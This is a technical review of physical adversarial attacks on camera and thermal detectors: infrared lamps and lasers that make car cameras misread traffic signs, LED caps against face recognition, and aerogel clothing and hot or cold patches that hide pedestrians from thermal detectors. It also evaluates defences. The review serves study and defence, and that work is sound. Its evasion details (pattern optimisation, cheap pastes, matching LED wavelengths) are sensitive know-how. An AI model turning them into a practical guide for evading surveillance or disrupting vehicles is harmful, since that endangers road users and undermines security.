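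An attacker could switch to visible light. Kühr and colleagues also built a visible version of their display, and its blue, cyan and magenta discs caused errors in every image of a stop sign at 5 to 20 metres. People can see those discs, but some visible attacks are hard to notice. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, argue that IR-cut filters easily remove infrared spots from faces, and they used room lighting instead. Their lamps flicker too fast for people to notice, but a sensor that reads its image row by row records bright and dark stripes. The stripes hid faces from three detectors in 98 to 100% of cases. This attack requires control of the room's lamps, which few people have at a border gate.

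### Why cameras go without the filter

The case for admitting infrared light is strongest for security cameras, which rely on their own infrared LEDs at night. The owner could install visible lamps instead, but these would disturb neighbours and draw attention to the camera.

For cars, the benefit of leaving out the infrared filter depends on which lamps light the road. Halogen headlights emit a lot of near-infrared, while white LED headlights emit almost none. On an unlit road, a car with LED headlights gains little from an unfiltered camera unless it also has an infrared lamp. Kühr and colleagues used LED headlights in their night tests, and with the display off, both classifiers recognised every sign from up to 20 metres away. The classifiers must have relied almost entirely on visible light, which a filter would have let through.

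Signs are an easy case, however, because they reflect headlights strongly. An unfiltered camera may be more useful for spotting a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk, when the sky still supplies some near-infrared. Zimmer and colleagues, citing earlier work on vehicle sensors, also say that an unfiltered camera helps with lane markings. Neither they nor Kühr and colleagues measured how much a filter would harm a car's night vision, so car makers' preference for unfiltered cameras is hard to judge.

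Cost is a weaker reason for leaving out the infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues object that the cost would add up, since Tesla sold more than 600,000 cars in the United States in 2023, each with several cameras. Neither they nor Zhou and colleagues, who made the same objection for ordinary cameras, give a price. Sato and colleagues note that commercial cameras usually have the filter. Raspberry Pi, which makes one of the cameras Zimmer and colleagues used, launched that camera in 2023 at the same price with or without the filter. Even if a filter suitable for cars added a dollar per camera, a car with eight cameras would cost only eight dollars more.

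Changing cars already on the road would cost far more, because a workshop would have to replace or open a sealed camera and then realign it. The manufacturer might also have to retrain the software, which was trained on images with an infrared tint.

### Which cameras have one

Car makers seldom say whether their cameras have an infrared filter, according to Sato and colleagues, although an attacker may be able to find out from datasheets or reports by people who have taken the cameras apart. The best evidence concerns the Tesla Model 3. Wang and colleagues found in 2021 that infrared light appeared magenta in images from its cameras and from those of a commercial self-driving platform. Tesla has introduced new cameras since then, so the result may not hold for its current cars.

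Zimmer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Mobileye and Mercedes also use cameras sensitive to near-infrared. They also mention patents for such cameras, but a patent does not show what a company installs. They name one current product without an infrared filter, the STURDeCAM88 from e-con Systems, but it is a camera module, not a car. None of these teams measured a car from 2025 or 2026, so their work does not show how many new cars are vulnerable.

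A windscreen absorbs some near-infrared, but probably not enough to replace a filter. In the driving tests by Zimmer and colleagues, the camera was on the rear-view mirror and presumably looked through the windscreen. The attack still worked in 80 to 99% of frames.

The evidence on phones and laptops is even older, and Zhou and colleagues checked only whether the cameras around them responded to infrared, not how strongly. Owners can repeat this check on a current phone by pointing a television remote at the camera and pressing a button. If no light appears on the screen, the filter blocks nearly all of the remote's infrared, but a camera with a good filter may still show a faint dot.

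Security cameras are easier to classify, because any camera in night mode is working without its filter, whatever its maker says about daytime use.

### Filtering part of the time or part of the light

A car could use the same switching filter as a security camera. By day, the filter would protect it against the laser and flashlight attacks that worked outdoors at about 1,000 lux. But the camera would remove the filter in the dark, when infrared attacks are easiest. Keeping the filter in place on lit streets and removing it only on unlit roads would leave the car exposed less often.

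A band-pass filter lets through only wavelengths close to that of the camera's own LEDs. For a camera with 850-nanometre LEDs, the range might be 825 to 875 nanometres. Such a filter would block the 808-nanometre lamp that Zimmer and colleagues used in most of their tests, but not the 850-nanometre lamp they tried first. It would also let through light from the LED cap (850 nanometres) and the spinning display (860 nanometres).

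An attacker can get light through the filter by buying LEDs of the same wavelength as the camera's, which manufacturers often list in their specifications. In daylight the filter could help the attacker, because it removes most of the sunlight that would otherwise overwhelm the LEDs. The filter also removes colour, so it suits night surveillance and face login better than reading traffic signs.

Some sensors have separate infrared pixels among the red, green and blue ones. These pixels measure how much near-infrared reaches each part of the image, and the camera subtracts it from the colours:

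corrected red = measured red − k × infrared reading

The factor k accounts for the different sensitivities of the two kinds of pixel. Suppose an infrared lamp raises the red value of a stop sign from 120 to 180, the nearby infrared pixel reads 50, and k is 1.2. The camera subtracts 1.2 × 50 = 60 from 180 and recovers the original 120. It can do the same for green and blue, each with its own factor, and still use the infrared reading for night vision.

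Subtraction fails if the light is strong enough to push the colour pixels to their maximum value. A pixel at 255 might have recorded 260 or 2,000 with a larger range, so the camera cannot work out the original colour. The disc in the tests by Kühr and colleagues was this bright at its centre. The infrared pixels could still show that something was wrong, but the covered part of the sign would be lost. Infrared pixels also take up space on the sensor, which leaves fewer pixels for colour and detail.

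Zimmer and colleagues mention experimental sensors meant to give accurate colours by day and stay sensitive to infrared at night. Like a switching filter, these could leave a car exposed to infrared attacks after dark. Neither Zimmer and colleagues nor Kühr and colleagues tested their attacks on such a sensor or on one with infrared pixels.

Road authorities could protect the sign instead of the camera by covering the sign with a film that absorbs infrared. Zimmer and colleagues tried several films on a 20 km/h sign and found that the films made it considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light, though they give no figures. A film would also not stop the spinning display, because the display's LEDs are in front of the sign and shine directly at the camera.

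### Software that looks for infrared light

Software can examine an image for traces of infrared and needs no new hardware. Three teams tested such a check, each against its own attack on traffic signs:

| Check and attack | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Kühr and colleagues, colour fringes from the spinning display | 55 to 99%, depending on the test | 2 in about 27,000 images |
| Sato and colleagues, grain in the laser spot, day | 96% | 2.7% |
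| Sato and colleagues, grain in the laser spot, night | 92% | 6.7% |
| Zimmer and colleagues, number of shapes in the flashlight pattern, still camera | 98% | 0% |
| Zimmer and colleagues, number of shapes in the flashlight pattern, moving car | 75% | 3.4% |

Kühr and colleagues' program looks for overexposed areas, where red, green and blue are all close to their maximum. On their sensor, the edge of infrared glare contains more very bright red and blue pixels than green ones. The program counts these pixels around each overexposed area and raises an alarm if both red and blue outnumber green. This pattern depends on the sensor, so each camera model would need its own rule.

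The very low false-alarm rate was measured on images of the same test scenes with the LEDs off. In ordinary traffic, tail lights, neon signs or low sun might produce similar colours. The check also requires an overexposed area, so it would probably miss a weaker infrared tint such as the flashlight's.

Sato and colleagues detect infrared lasers by looking for speckle, the grainy pattern of bright and dark dots that forms when laser light hits a rough surface and the reflected waves interfere with one another. They select areas with the colours that infrared produces on their camera, roughly orange by day and violet at night, and measure how sharply the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. They tested 75 attacked and 75 normal images for each time of day, all from one camera. LEDs and flashlights produce no strong speckle, so the check works only against lasers.

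Zimmer and colleagues detect their flashlight attack by counting shapes. The flashlight pattern breaks a sign into many small patches, which *Segment Anything*, a general program for dividing images into objects, then outlines. If the program finds more shapes than a set limit, the system treats the image as an attack. With a still camera, the check had an F1 score of 99%, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The check raised no false alarms, but the test included only 54 normal images, so this is weak evidence that false alarms would be rare on the road.

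In a moving car, the F1 score fell to 85%, and the defence missed a quarter of the attacked images. Zimmer and colleagues suspect that distant signs were too small for the program to divide accurately. They also lowered the limit from 22 shapes to 9 for this test, and chose both limits using the same images on which they measured the results. A real car would need a single limit, set in advance, that works for both near and distant signs. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would mean about one false alarm per second while a normal sign is in view.

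Wang and colleagues proposed a way to detect the fake traffic lights they created with infrared LEDs. As Sato and colleagues explain, it relies on the reflection that a real traffic light casts on the road and the attacker's LEDs do not. It can't protect traffic signs, which give off no light of their own.

To protect face recognition, Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for the purple spots that their LED cap produces. They say their calibration program can find these spots, but the program needs a matching photo with the LEDs off. A face recognition system normally lacks one, because the person's stored picture may differ in lighting, make-up and age. Zhou and colleagues report no test of detection from a single photo. When the cap is used for evasion, the software finds no face to crop, so a check on the cropped face would also miss the attack.

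### Attackers who know about the check

None of these checks has been tested against an attacker who designs the light to avoid it. This is a serious gap because such attackers have defeated many earlier defences. Sato and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust defences that look for unusual patterns, yet their own speckle check looks for such patterns too. An attacker might keep the spinning display just below overexposure, or use a flashlight pattern with fewer shapes. In tests on real infrared photos, Zimmer and colleagues found that patterns with only 16 shaded squares still caused an error every time, but they did not test whether their shape counter would catch those patterns.

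Some defences have a guarantee that holds regardless of what the attacker knows. Sato and colleagues tested the best-known one, PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of an image in turn and classifies each version. If all the classifications agree, it certifies the label as safe from any attack that fits under the cover. This works for a photo of a dog, which is usually still recognisable with one part hidden, but it works badly for traffic signs, because covering one digit can change the speed limit shown or make it unreadable.

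In simulated laser attacks, PatchCleanser reduced average accuracy from 29% to 4% and certified a wrong label in 54% of cases. It also reduced accuracy on normal signs from 95% to 82%. One classifier correctly classified every attacked stop sign without PatchCleanser, but none with it. The flashlight pattern would cause a further problem because it covers the whole sign, so masking part of the sign cannot hide it.

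Zimmer and colleagues also tried making the classifier itself harder to fool. In digital tests in near darkness, their attack fooled an undefended classifier 95% of the time. Slightly blurring the image reduced this to 62%, and training the classifier on attacked images reduced it to 63%. Their shape counter let through only 25% of attacks in the moving car, but that result is only roughly comparable because the test used real photos in brighter light.

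A filter removes the infrared so that the car can read the sign, but even a perfect detector can only warn that the reading is unreliable. If the car then ignores the sign, an attacker who wanted to hide a stop sign has succeeded. The car therefore needs another source of information about the sign, such as a second camera with a filter.

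## From light bulbs to insulated clothing: hiding people from thermal detectors

An infrared lamp barely affects a thermal camera, so a person who wants to hide from thermal detectors has to change the heat the camera records. Since 2021, Xiaopei Zhu, Xiaolin Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing have tried this with a board of light bulbs, two kinds of insulated clothing and clothing with built-in heaters. They designed each new version to fix faults in the earlier ones.

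### A board of light bulbs

In visible light, an attacker can optimise a pattern by computer, pixel by pixel, and print almost any result. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, began by optimising a thermal pattern the same way. In stored images, it lowered the accuracy of the detector YOLOv3 by about 75%. But the pattern was a fine speckle of many greys, and they knew of no easy way to produce so many different temperatures side by side.

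The researchers therefore started with a pattern they could build from small bulbs. In a thermal image, a small bulb appears as a bright spot that fades outwards. They measured the temperature along several lines through the spot and fitted it with a Gaussian curve, as Zhou and colleagues did for LED spots on a face. The measurements fixed the curve's height and width, so the computer could change only the position of each bulb. A pattern of 22 bulbs therefore had 44 adjustable numbers, two coordinates for each bulb.

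To choose the positions, the computer pasted the simulated board onto the upper bodies of pedestrians in thermal street images and moved the spots to lower YOLOv3's confidence. It also rotated the board by up to 20 degrees and varied its position, brightness and contrast at random. Average precision (AP) fell by 46 percentage points with nine bulbs, by 64.12 points with 22, and by only slightly more with 36.

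The researchers counted the detector's results on the unaltered images as correct, so AP started at 100%. The bulb pattern lowered it to about 36%, and a blank patch of the same size lowered it by 29.69 points, to about 70%. Anything held in front of the chest hides the middle of the warm silhouette, so nearly half of the bulb pattern's effect could come from covering the body.

A patch of random noise reduced detection slightly less than the blank one, so variation in brightness is not enough by itself. But neither control had bulbs in random positions, so the test cannot separate the effect of the warm spots from that of their arrangement.

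For the physical test, several people walked the same path three times, carrying the bulb board, a blank board or nothing. The researchers filmed them indoors and outdoors, at distances of 3 to 15 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side, and collected 1,853 frames for each condition. The bulb board lowered AP by 34.48 points and the blank board by 14.91. The bulb board's effect was about half as large as in the digital test, and the detector must still have found the person in much of the footage.

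A flat board also works only from the front. In their later work on visible-thermal clothing, Zhu and colleagues put the useful range of such designs at about 30 degrees to either side. Anyone nearby would notice a person carrying a board of glowing bulbs.

### How insulation becomes a dark patch

Insulation needs no battery and can cover a whole garment. Ordinary cloth absorbs or scatters nearly all the thermal radiation from the skin, so a thermal camera records the outer surface of the clothes. The temperature of that surface depends on what is underneath.

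The body keeps the skin at roughly 33 to 35 °C. Heat flows from the skin through the clothing, and the outer surface loses it by warming the air and by radiating. The surface warms up until it loses heat as fast as it receives it. If the heat flows straight outwards and the surroundings are at air temperature, the surface settles at about:

T_surface = T_air + (T_skin − T_air) × R_air / (R_air + R_clothing)

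R_clothing is the resistance to heat passing through the clothes, and R_air is the resistance to heat leaving their outer surface. Extra insulation increases R_clothing, so less heat gets through and the surface settles closer to air temperature. A cooler surface emits less radiation, so the camera shows it as a darker area.

Suppose the skin is at 34 °C and the air at 20 °C. With plausible thermal resistances of 0.05 square metre kelvins per watt for a thin coat and 0.12 for still air, the coat's surface settles at 29.9 °C. Aerogel, a solid full of tiny air-filled pores, insulates well even in a thin layer. If a piece of aerogel adds a resistance of 0.30, the surface above it settles at 23.6 °C. This difference of about six degrees is easy to detect, since the camera that filmed the bulb board could detect differences of less than 0.1 degrees.

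Lee, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating Clothing Thermal Insulation Using an Infrared Camera*, measured the same effect on seated men in a room at 22 to 23 °C. After half an hour, the surface of the men's upper clothing averaged 29.5 °C for shirts, 26.9 °C for spring jackets and 25.1 °C for winter jackets, while their faces stayed at 33 to 34 °C.

Lee and colleagues also wrapped one man's upper body in air-filled film under a tight shirt. The shirt's surface was 30.6 °C without the film and 29.5 °C with two layers. The room was 0.4 °C cooler in the second test, which explains part of the drop, but the rest shows that hidden insulation can make the outside of a garment look darker in a thermal image.

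### Clothing cut from a repeating pattern

In *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022), the Tsinghua group replaced the bulbs with aerogel and the board with clothing. In a thermal image, the insulated areas look dark and the bare areas look bright, so the clothing's two-tone pattern resembles a QR code.

Clothing is harder to design than a board because a tailor cuts the cloth into pieces, and the camera sees a different part whenever the wearer turns. One large picture would fail when only half of it faced the camera, so the researchers designed a small tile that repeats across the cloth.

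In the simulation, the computer cut a random piece from cloth patterned with a repeating tile, distorted it to imitate folds and placed it on a person in a thermal image. It then altered the tile to lower the detector's score and repeated the process with other pieces. This is expectation over transformation, with the position of the cut as one of the random changes. The tile has to work on average across all the pieces, so a tailor can cut the cloth anywhere.

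Because the pattern repeats, moving the cut by exactly one tile gives the same piece, so the computer only has to consider shifts within a single tile. The same pattern can therefore cover a larger garment.

In filmed tests against YOLOv3, the clothing lowered AP by 64.6 points. A random pattern of insulated squares lowered it by 28.3 points, fully insulated clothing by 22.8 and ordinary clothing by 4.0. The researchers report attack success rates (ASR) only for particular angles and distances. The rates were above 80% at three to seven metres.

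The fully insulated clothing serves the same purpose as the blank board. It blocks more heat than the patterned clothing but hides the wearer much less effectively. The insulated area still has the outline of a body, and the head remains warm, which is probably enough for the detector to find a person in most cases. Randomly arranged insulation worked only slightly better than full insulation, so most of the patterned clothing's benefit came from the optimised arrangement.

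The group also tried heat instead of insulation. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding from infrared detectors in real world with adversarial clothes*, put flexible carbon-fibre heaters into clothing and optimised the pattern they formed. They included a control that the bulb test had lacked, with the same kind of heaters in random positions. These were the falls in YOLOv3's AP in the filmed tests, in percentage points:

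| Design | Optimised pattern | Random pattern | Plain cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board | 34.5 | – | 14.9 |
| Aerogel clothing | 64.6 | 28.3 | 22.8 |
| Carbon-heater clothing | 44.0 | 19.2 | – |

For both kinds of clothing, the optimised pattern had more than twice the effect of the random one. The table is less useful for ranking the designs, because the group filmed them in separate experiments. One advantage of heaters over insulation is that they can be warmer than the skin and so create contrast even on a hot day. But they need power, and the group later returned to aerogel.

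### Clothing designed on a 3D model

The first aerogel clothing took seven people 15 days to make, according to Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*. The insulation was on the outside and looked strange, and a flat simulation of cloth could not accurately predict how the garment would look on a body. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches With Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), by another team, also criticised the bulb board and the aerogel clothing as hard to make.

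The 2026 design has 36 square aerogel patches hidden inside an ordinary coat. To decide where to put them, the researchers built 3D models of a body and a coat, each made of thousands of small flat faces. They unfolded each model's surface flat, like the sheet for a paper model, and covered it with real thermal photographs. When the computer folded the surface back into shape, the model had the warm and cool areas of real clothing instead of a uniform grey.

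A coat looks different to a thermal camera by day and by night, and indoors and outdoors. The researchers made a separate surface for each of these four combinations and switched between them at random during optimisation. The group had already used 3D modelling in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), a study of stickers that hide cars from thermal detectors.

A renderer, the program that turns a 3D model into an image, normally produces only the picture. A differentiable renderer can also calculate how each pixel would change if a patch moved slightly. With white-box access, the researchers could combine this with the detector's response to each pixel:

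effect of moving a patch on the score = sum over all pixels of (effect of the pixel on the score × effect of the move on the pixel)

If moving a patch to the right would raise the detector's score, the computer moves it to the left. It adjusts the patch's vertical position and angle in the same way, so the 36 patches have 108 numbers to adjust, three for each patch. In each round, the computer views the model from a random direction, so the patches on the back and sides have to work too. It also shifts and rotates the patches slightly and varies their brightness, to allow for the wearer's movement and changes in temperature.

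The researchers added a second goal of keeping the patches apart, because overlapping patches waste insulation and are awkward to attach. This raised the digital ASR from 72.66% to 86.38%. When they gave the spacing ten times as much weight, the rate fell to 76.61%, presumably because deceiving the detector then counted for too little.

In the same digital tests, randomly placed patches hid the person in 38.19% of cases, and ordinary clothing in 4.65%. As the number of patches increased, the rate rose from 22% with six to 86% with 36, then fell to 84% with 60. The small drop fits the weak result for fully insulated clothing, since adding patches gradually turns a coat into one large dark area.

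The hidden patches probably show up because each one cools the cloth above it, as the film did under the shirt in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues instead attribute the effect to thermal imaging penetrating clothing. *HOTCOLD Block* (2022), which used a search program to place cheaper warming and cooling patches, also found that an extra garment on top hardly changed the thermal image.

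For the physical test, the researchers filmed volunteers from a group of eight as they turned on the spot, three, five or seven metres from the camera. They recorded 100 videos and took 2,000 frames for each type of clothing. These are the shares of cases in which the detector YOLOv9 missed the person:

| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Random patches | 26.53% | 23.03% |
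| Optimised patches | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The random coat is a good control because it is the same kind of coat with the same number of aerogel squares. Assuming the optimised coat hid everyone the random coat hid, it also hid about 70% of the people the random coat left visible. Insulation alone therefore had a much smaller effect than the arrangement of the squares.

The confidence threshold was 0.7, higher than the 0.3 to 0.6 used in other studies of thermal attacks, which raises all the success rates. In digital tests, however, the optimised pattern did much better than the random one at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A more serious limitation is that the 2,000 frames for each type of clothing show at most eight different people.

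### Hot weather, wind and hours of wear

Insulation creates contrast only if the air is cooler than the skin. The formula for surface temperature gives these results for the thin coat and the aerogel patch, with the skin at 34 °C throughout:

| Air | Surface of the coat | Surface above the aerogel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C, still | 26.9 °C | 16.1 °C | 10.8 °C |
| 20 °C, still | 29.9 °C | 23.6 °C | 6.3 °C |
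| 20 °C, breeze of about 3 m/s | 26.2 °C | 21.4 °C | 4.8 °C |
| 30 °C, still | 32.8 °C | 31.0 °C | 1.8 °C |

The calculation is simplified, since skin under clothes also cools in cold weather, but it explains why the pattern fades in the heat. Zhu and colleagues report that the patches become hard to distinguish from the rest of the coat when the air is above about 30 °C. They do not give an ASR for such days or compare summer with winter.

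The researchers tested the clothing in different weather, and the attack success rate was 78.08% in sunshine, 75.83% under cloud and 74.58% in fog. These small differences suggest that the clothing does not need a clear sky to work. The effect of temperature is unclear because the researchers do not report how warm it was in each test.

Wind carries heat away from the surface, which brings both the bare and the insulated areas closer to air temperature and weakens the pattern. Wind can also disturb the warm air trapped inside clothing. In *Thermoregulatory responses to air temperature of −5 °C at different wind speeds*, a wind of 4.5 metres per second reduced the insulation of a winter outfit to 55% of its value in the calmest condition. Zhu and colleagues do not report results by wind speed.

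The fit of the coat matters for a similar reason. Cloth that presses against the skin is warmer than cloth that hangs away from the body, where the air gap insulates it and darkens areas that the design needs to be bright. Heat also flows sideways around the edges of each patch, so the sharp squares in the simulation have soft borders in a real thermal image.

The attack success rate fell from 83.17% to 77.83% over five hours of wear, with most of the decline after the second hour. Aerogel slows body heat but does not stop it, so the patches start to warm as soon as someone puts on the coat. A layer this thin probably reaches a steady temperature within minutes, so this warming is unlikely to explain the later decline. Sweat could explain it, because damp cloth conducts heat better, and so could the patches gradually shifting. The researchers did not investigate the cause.

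### Angle, distance and posture

The 2026 clothing solved the bulb board's viewing-angle problem. At five metres, the ASR stayed above 77% from every direction, though it was lowest from the sides, where the coat has less room for patches.

When volunteers faced the camera, the ASR was above 78% from three to eight metres but dropped quickly beyond that, because the pattern then covers too few pixels to affect the detector. The limit depends on the camera, since a longer lens would show the pattern clearly from further away. With a lens like the one in the tests, the clothing might hide someone in a corridor or at a doorway. It would probably not hide a pedestrian from a car at 50 km/h, which has to detect people well beyond the clothing's range to stop in time.

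Posture also affects the result, because the 3D model stands with its arms hanging down. The ASR was 81.06% for volunteers with their arms down, 73.22% with their arms spread and 60.79% with their arms crossed over the patches. It was lowest, at 56.19%, for people who sat with their arms crossed. A bag held in front of the chest would probably weaken the attack in the same way.

An ASR of 77% also means the person is still detected in almost a quarter of frames, or about seven times a second at 30 frames a second. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that surveillance software usually tracks people from frame to frame, so hiding someone in single images may achieve little. A tracker could easily bridge short gaps between detections but would have more difficulty with long ones, for example if detection failed whenever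 the wearer faced the camera. Zhu and colleagues scored each frame separately and do not report how long anyone stayed hidden.

### Transfer to other detectors

In all these tests, the researchers had access to the target detector and optimised the pattern against it. The bulb pattern was much weaker against detectors it was not designed for. In digital tests, it lowered AP by 11.60 points for Cascade R-CNN and 25.86 for RetinaNet. A blank patch lowered YOLOv3's AP by more than either of these amounts. The researchers did not test a blank patch on Cascade R-CNN or RetinaNet, so the pattern's whole effect on them may have come from covering the body.

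An attacker can improve transfer by optimising one pattern against several detectors at once. The computer looks for a pattern that lowers the sum of their scores, so the pattern cannot rely on the weakness of a single model. For the bulb board, Zhu and colleagues used YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The resulting pattern lowered AP by 35.28 points for Cascade R-CNN and 46.95 for RetinaNet in digital tests, and by 21.67 and 25.17 points when the board was filmed.

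The 2026 study made the same comparison with two real coats. One had a pattern optimised against YOLOv9 alone, and the other a pattern optimised against YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR. These are some of the success rates against detectors that the researchers had not used in either optimisation:

| Detector | Pattern for YOLOv9 alone | Pattern for three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 50.11% | 68.33% |
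| YOLOv11 | 41.91% | 62.55% |
| Mask R-CNN | 39.22% | 68.04% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 31.06% | 59.73% |
| DINO | 18.55% | 57.29% |

The first coat transferred best to other versions of YOLO. Its 18.55% success rate against DINO is lower than the rate for random patches against YOLOv9, so the pattern may have had no effect there. The second coat worked in more than half of cases against every detector in the table, so insulation alone probably doesn't explain its success. But the researchers did not test random patches on these detectors either.

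The unfamiliar detectors were also fairly similar to the familiar ones. YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 are related to YOLOv9, Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN build on Faster R-CNN, and DINO belongs to the same family as Deformable DETR. The results therefore apply best to an attacker who can guess the general type of detector and obtain a similar one. A system with a different design might be harder to fool.

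## Cold and warm patches found by search

The aerogel clothing of Zhu and colleagues required access to the detector's internals (white-box access) and a lot of handwork. Since 2022, other researchers have tried simpler patches, each at a single temperature. A thermal camera records such a patch as a plain dark or bright area, so the attacker only has to choose its outline and its place on the body. A computer can search for both using far fewer parameters than a full pattern needs, often without white-box access.

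### A swarm of candidate designs

*HOTCOLD Block* used a warming paste that averages 53 °C for six hours and a cooling paste that stays at 24 °C for four. Both are commercial products, and together they cost less than a dollar. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the warming paste appeared in thermal images at about 0.9 and the cooling paste at about 0.2. Patches about as bright as the body had the least effect, so the researchers used the cold value in their simulations.

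Each design consisted of positions for several patches and an outline, which the computer chose by switching the squares of a three-by-three grid on or off. Because each square can only be on or off, the usual gradient methods do not suit this search. The researchers instead used particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the detector's confidence scores.

The search starts with 100 random designs, called particles. The computer draws each design on people in thermal images and records how confident the detector still is. It stores the best design that each particle has reached so far and the best that any particle has reached. Then it moves every particle by a step:

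step = w × previous step + a × (particle's best − current position) + b × (swarm's best − current position)

Suppose a patch is 40 pixels from the left edge and its last step moved it 10 pixels to the right. This particle's best design had the patch at 50, and the swarm's best had it at 60. If the weights w, a and b are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the next step is 5 + 2 + 6 = 13 pixels, and the patch moves to 53. The first term keeps the particles exploring, and the other two pull them towards positions that scored well. The score also penalizes larger patches, because small ones are easier to hide.

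In digital tests against YOLOv5, searching for the best positions for the cold patches helped much less when the patches covered more of the body. Four fairly small patches hid 40.4% of people in optimised positions and 23.9% in random positions without overlap. Seven larger patches hid 89.9% and 88.4%, respectively.

The physical test used only 112 images, taken with a phone camera attachment that records 160 by 120 pixels. The attack success rate was above 90% at one and two metres but only about 34% at three and four. The researchers suggest that the camera's low resolution distorted the patches at longer range. They did not film randomly placed pastes, so the good results at close range could come partly from the amount of paste. They acknowledge that the attack weakens when the wearer turns, because the patches go out of view.

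### An outline learned by gradient

Xingxing Wei, Jie Yu and Yao Huang of Beihang University went back to aerogel and white-box access, but used a patch with a freely drawn outline. Their design in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches With Learnable Shapes and Locations* is a mask, which gives every pixel on the person's body a number m between 0 and 1:

new brightness = (1 − m) × original brightness + m × brightness of aerogel

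When m is 0 the pixel is unchanged, and when m is 1 the aerogel covers it completely. Because m can take values in between, the computer can calculate how a small change in m at each pixel would affect the detector's score, and adjust all the pixels together.

On its own, this method produces a texture like a QR code, with many half-covered pixels, which can't be cut from a sheet. The researchers therefore added two terms to the score. One keeps the covered area small and pushes high values of m towards 1. The other gathers the covered pixels into a solid piece. For each pixel, it counts how many pairs of covered pixels among the eight neighbours touch each other. A pixel inside a solid area gets the highest score and an isolated speck gets zero. This measure is called the clustering coefficient and is also used in network research.

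In digital tests against YOLOv3, the solid outline lowered the attack success rate only slightly, from 100% without the extra terms to 93.6% with both. Moving the learned shape to random places reduced the rate to 59.7%, and putting simple shapes such as squares and triangles in the learned place reduced it to 54.2%. Simple shapes in random places never worked. But each patch had been fitted to one pedestrian, so any change was likely to lower the rate. The test does not show how well one patch would work on different people.

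For the physical test, the researchers filmed a person standing indoors, four metres from the camera, and then changed one condition at a time. They used a confidence threshold of 0.5:

| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Front view | 94.7% |
| 10 degrees to the side | 92.0% |
| 20 degrees to the side | 89.1% |
| 30 degrees to the side | 83.4% |
| Outdoors | 87.7% |
| Six metres away | 77.3% |
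| Sitting | 76.7% |

The paper's abstract claims more than 90% across different angles, distances, postures and scenes, but only the first two rows support that. Each condition lasted 20 seconds, or about 200 frames, and the wearer turned by no more than five degrees, so the frames within a condition are very similar. The researchers did not report a filmed test with a plain piece of aerogel of the same size.

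They also attacked a vehicle detector designed for aerial images. It missed the patched vehicle in 696 of 750 frames (92.8%) from one video. In the published examples, it still found an unpatched vehicle in the same picture, so the detector was working in those scenes.

Wei, Yu and Huang needed about half an hour to make a patch and estimated that the aerogel clothing would take ten hours. Zhu and colleagues' own figure for the clothing was much higher, at 15 days for seven people. The clothing works from many directions, while the patch covers a range of about 60 degrees. Wei, Yu and Huang suggest wearing at least six patches for all-round protection but did not test this.

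### Blocks, lines, triangles and ellipses

Most later designs of this kind come from Chengyin Hu and collaborators. In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023) replaced the nine-square outlines with hot and cold rectangles that could lie at any angle, and placed them on the wearer's front, sides and back. They searched with differential evolution, which Xie and colleagues later used for infrared-absorbing ink. In *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a particle swarm to position two lines, a triangle or an ellipse, which they laid out in cold patches. Two further papers used curves and grids.

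| Design | What the search changed | Digital ASR, optimised | Digital ASR, random | Average physical ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-square outlines, *HOTCOLD Block* | Position and outline | 40.4% | 23.9% | 65% at 1 to 4 m |
| Rectangles, Hu and colleagues | Position, length, angle, hot or cold | 49.2% | 44.6% | 93% at 3.8 to 8.6 m, from the front |
| Two lines, Tiliwalidi and colleagues | End points | 93.1% | – | 61.1% at 2 to 6 m |
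| Triangle, same study | Corners | 86.8% | – | 61.2% at 2 to 6 m |
| Ellipse, same study | Centre, width and height | 100% | – | 96.2% at 2 to 6 m |

There is only weak evidence for the steady progress that the table seems to show up to the ellipse. Optimising the rectangles raised the digital ASR by less than five percentage points over random placement. The rectangle study also compared its results with those published for HOTCOLD Block, which came from a different detector, shorter distances and a camera with far fewer pixels. When Tiliwalidi and colleagues repeated the HOTCOLD attack, its physical ASR was 51.6%.

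The ellipse needed an average of 2.6 queries per image in the digital test. The swarm search starts with random designs, so almost any ellipse must have worked, and the search can't have helped much. The ellipse also used 12 cold patches, against 8 for the lines and 10 for the triangle, so part of its advantage may come from the extra patches.

The ellipse alone had a physical ASR of 96.2%, compared with 59.7% for an ellipse combined with lines and 46.6% for an ellipse combined with a triangle. Tiliwalidi and colleagues point out that combinations are not always better but do not explain such a large drop. The wearer's pose or the exact position of the patches may have differed between tests. If such differences can halve the success rate, they could also account for the gap between the ellipse and the other single shapes.

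Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the older designs most directly in *Thermal Topology Collapse*. They adapted the HOTCOLD blocks, the curves and the grid to the same task of finding one pattern that works on everyone in a dataset. The HOTCOLD blocks, the oldest of the three, did best, averaging about 45%. The later shapes may still be better when fitted to one person, as their designers intended, but this result gives no sign of steady improvement.

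In the filmed tests of the rectangles, the ASR was 100% from the front at 3.8 metres, yet average precision (AP) was still 58.7%. At 8.6 metres and an angle of 120 degrees, the ASR was 86.4% and AP was 100%. AP counts low-scoring boxes, so both results are possible if the detector still placed boxes on the wearer with confidence scores below the threshold. A security system with a lower threshold might therefore have found the wearer in many of the frames that count as successful attacks.

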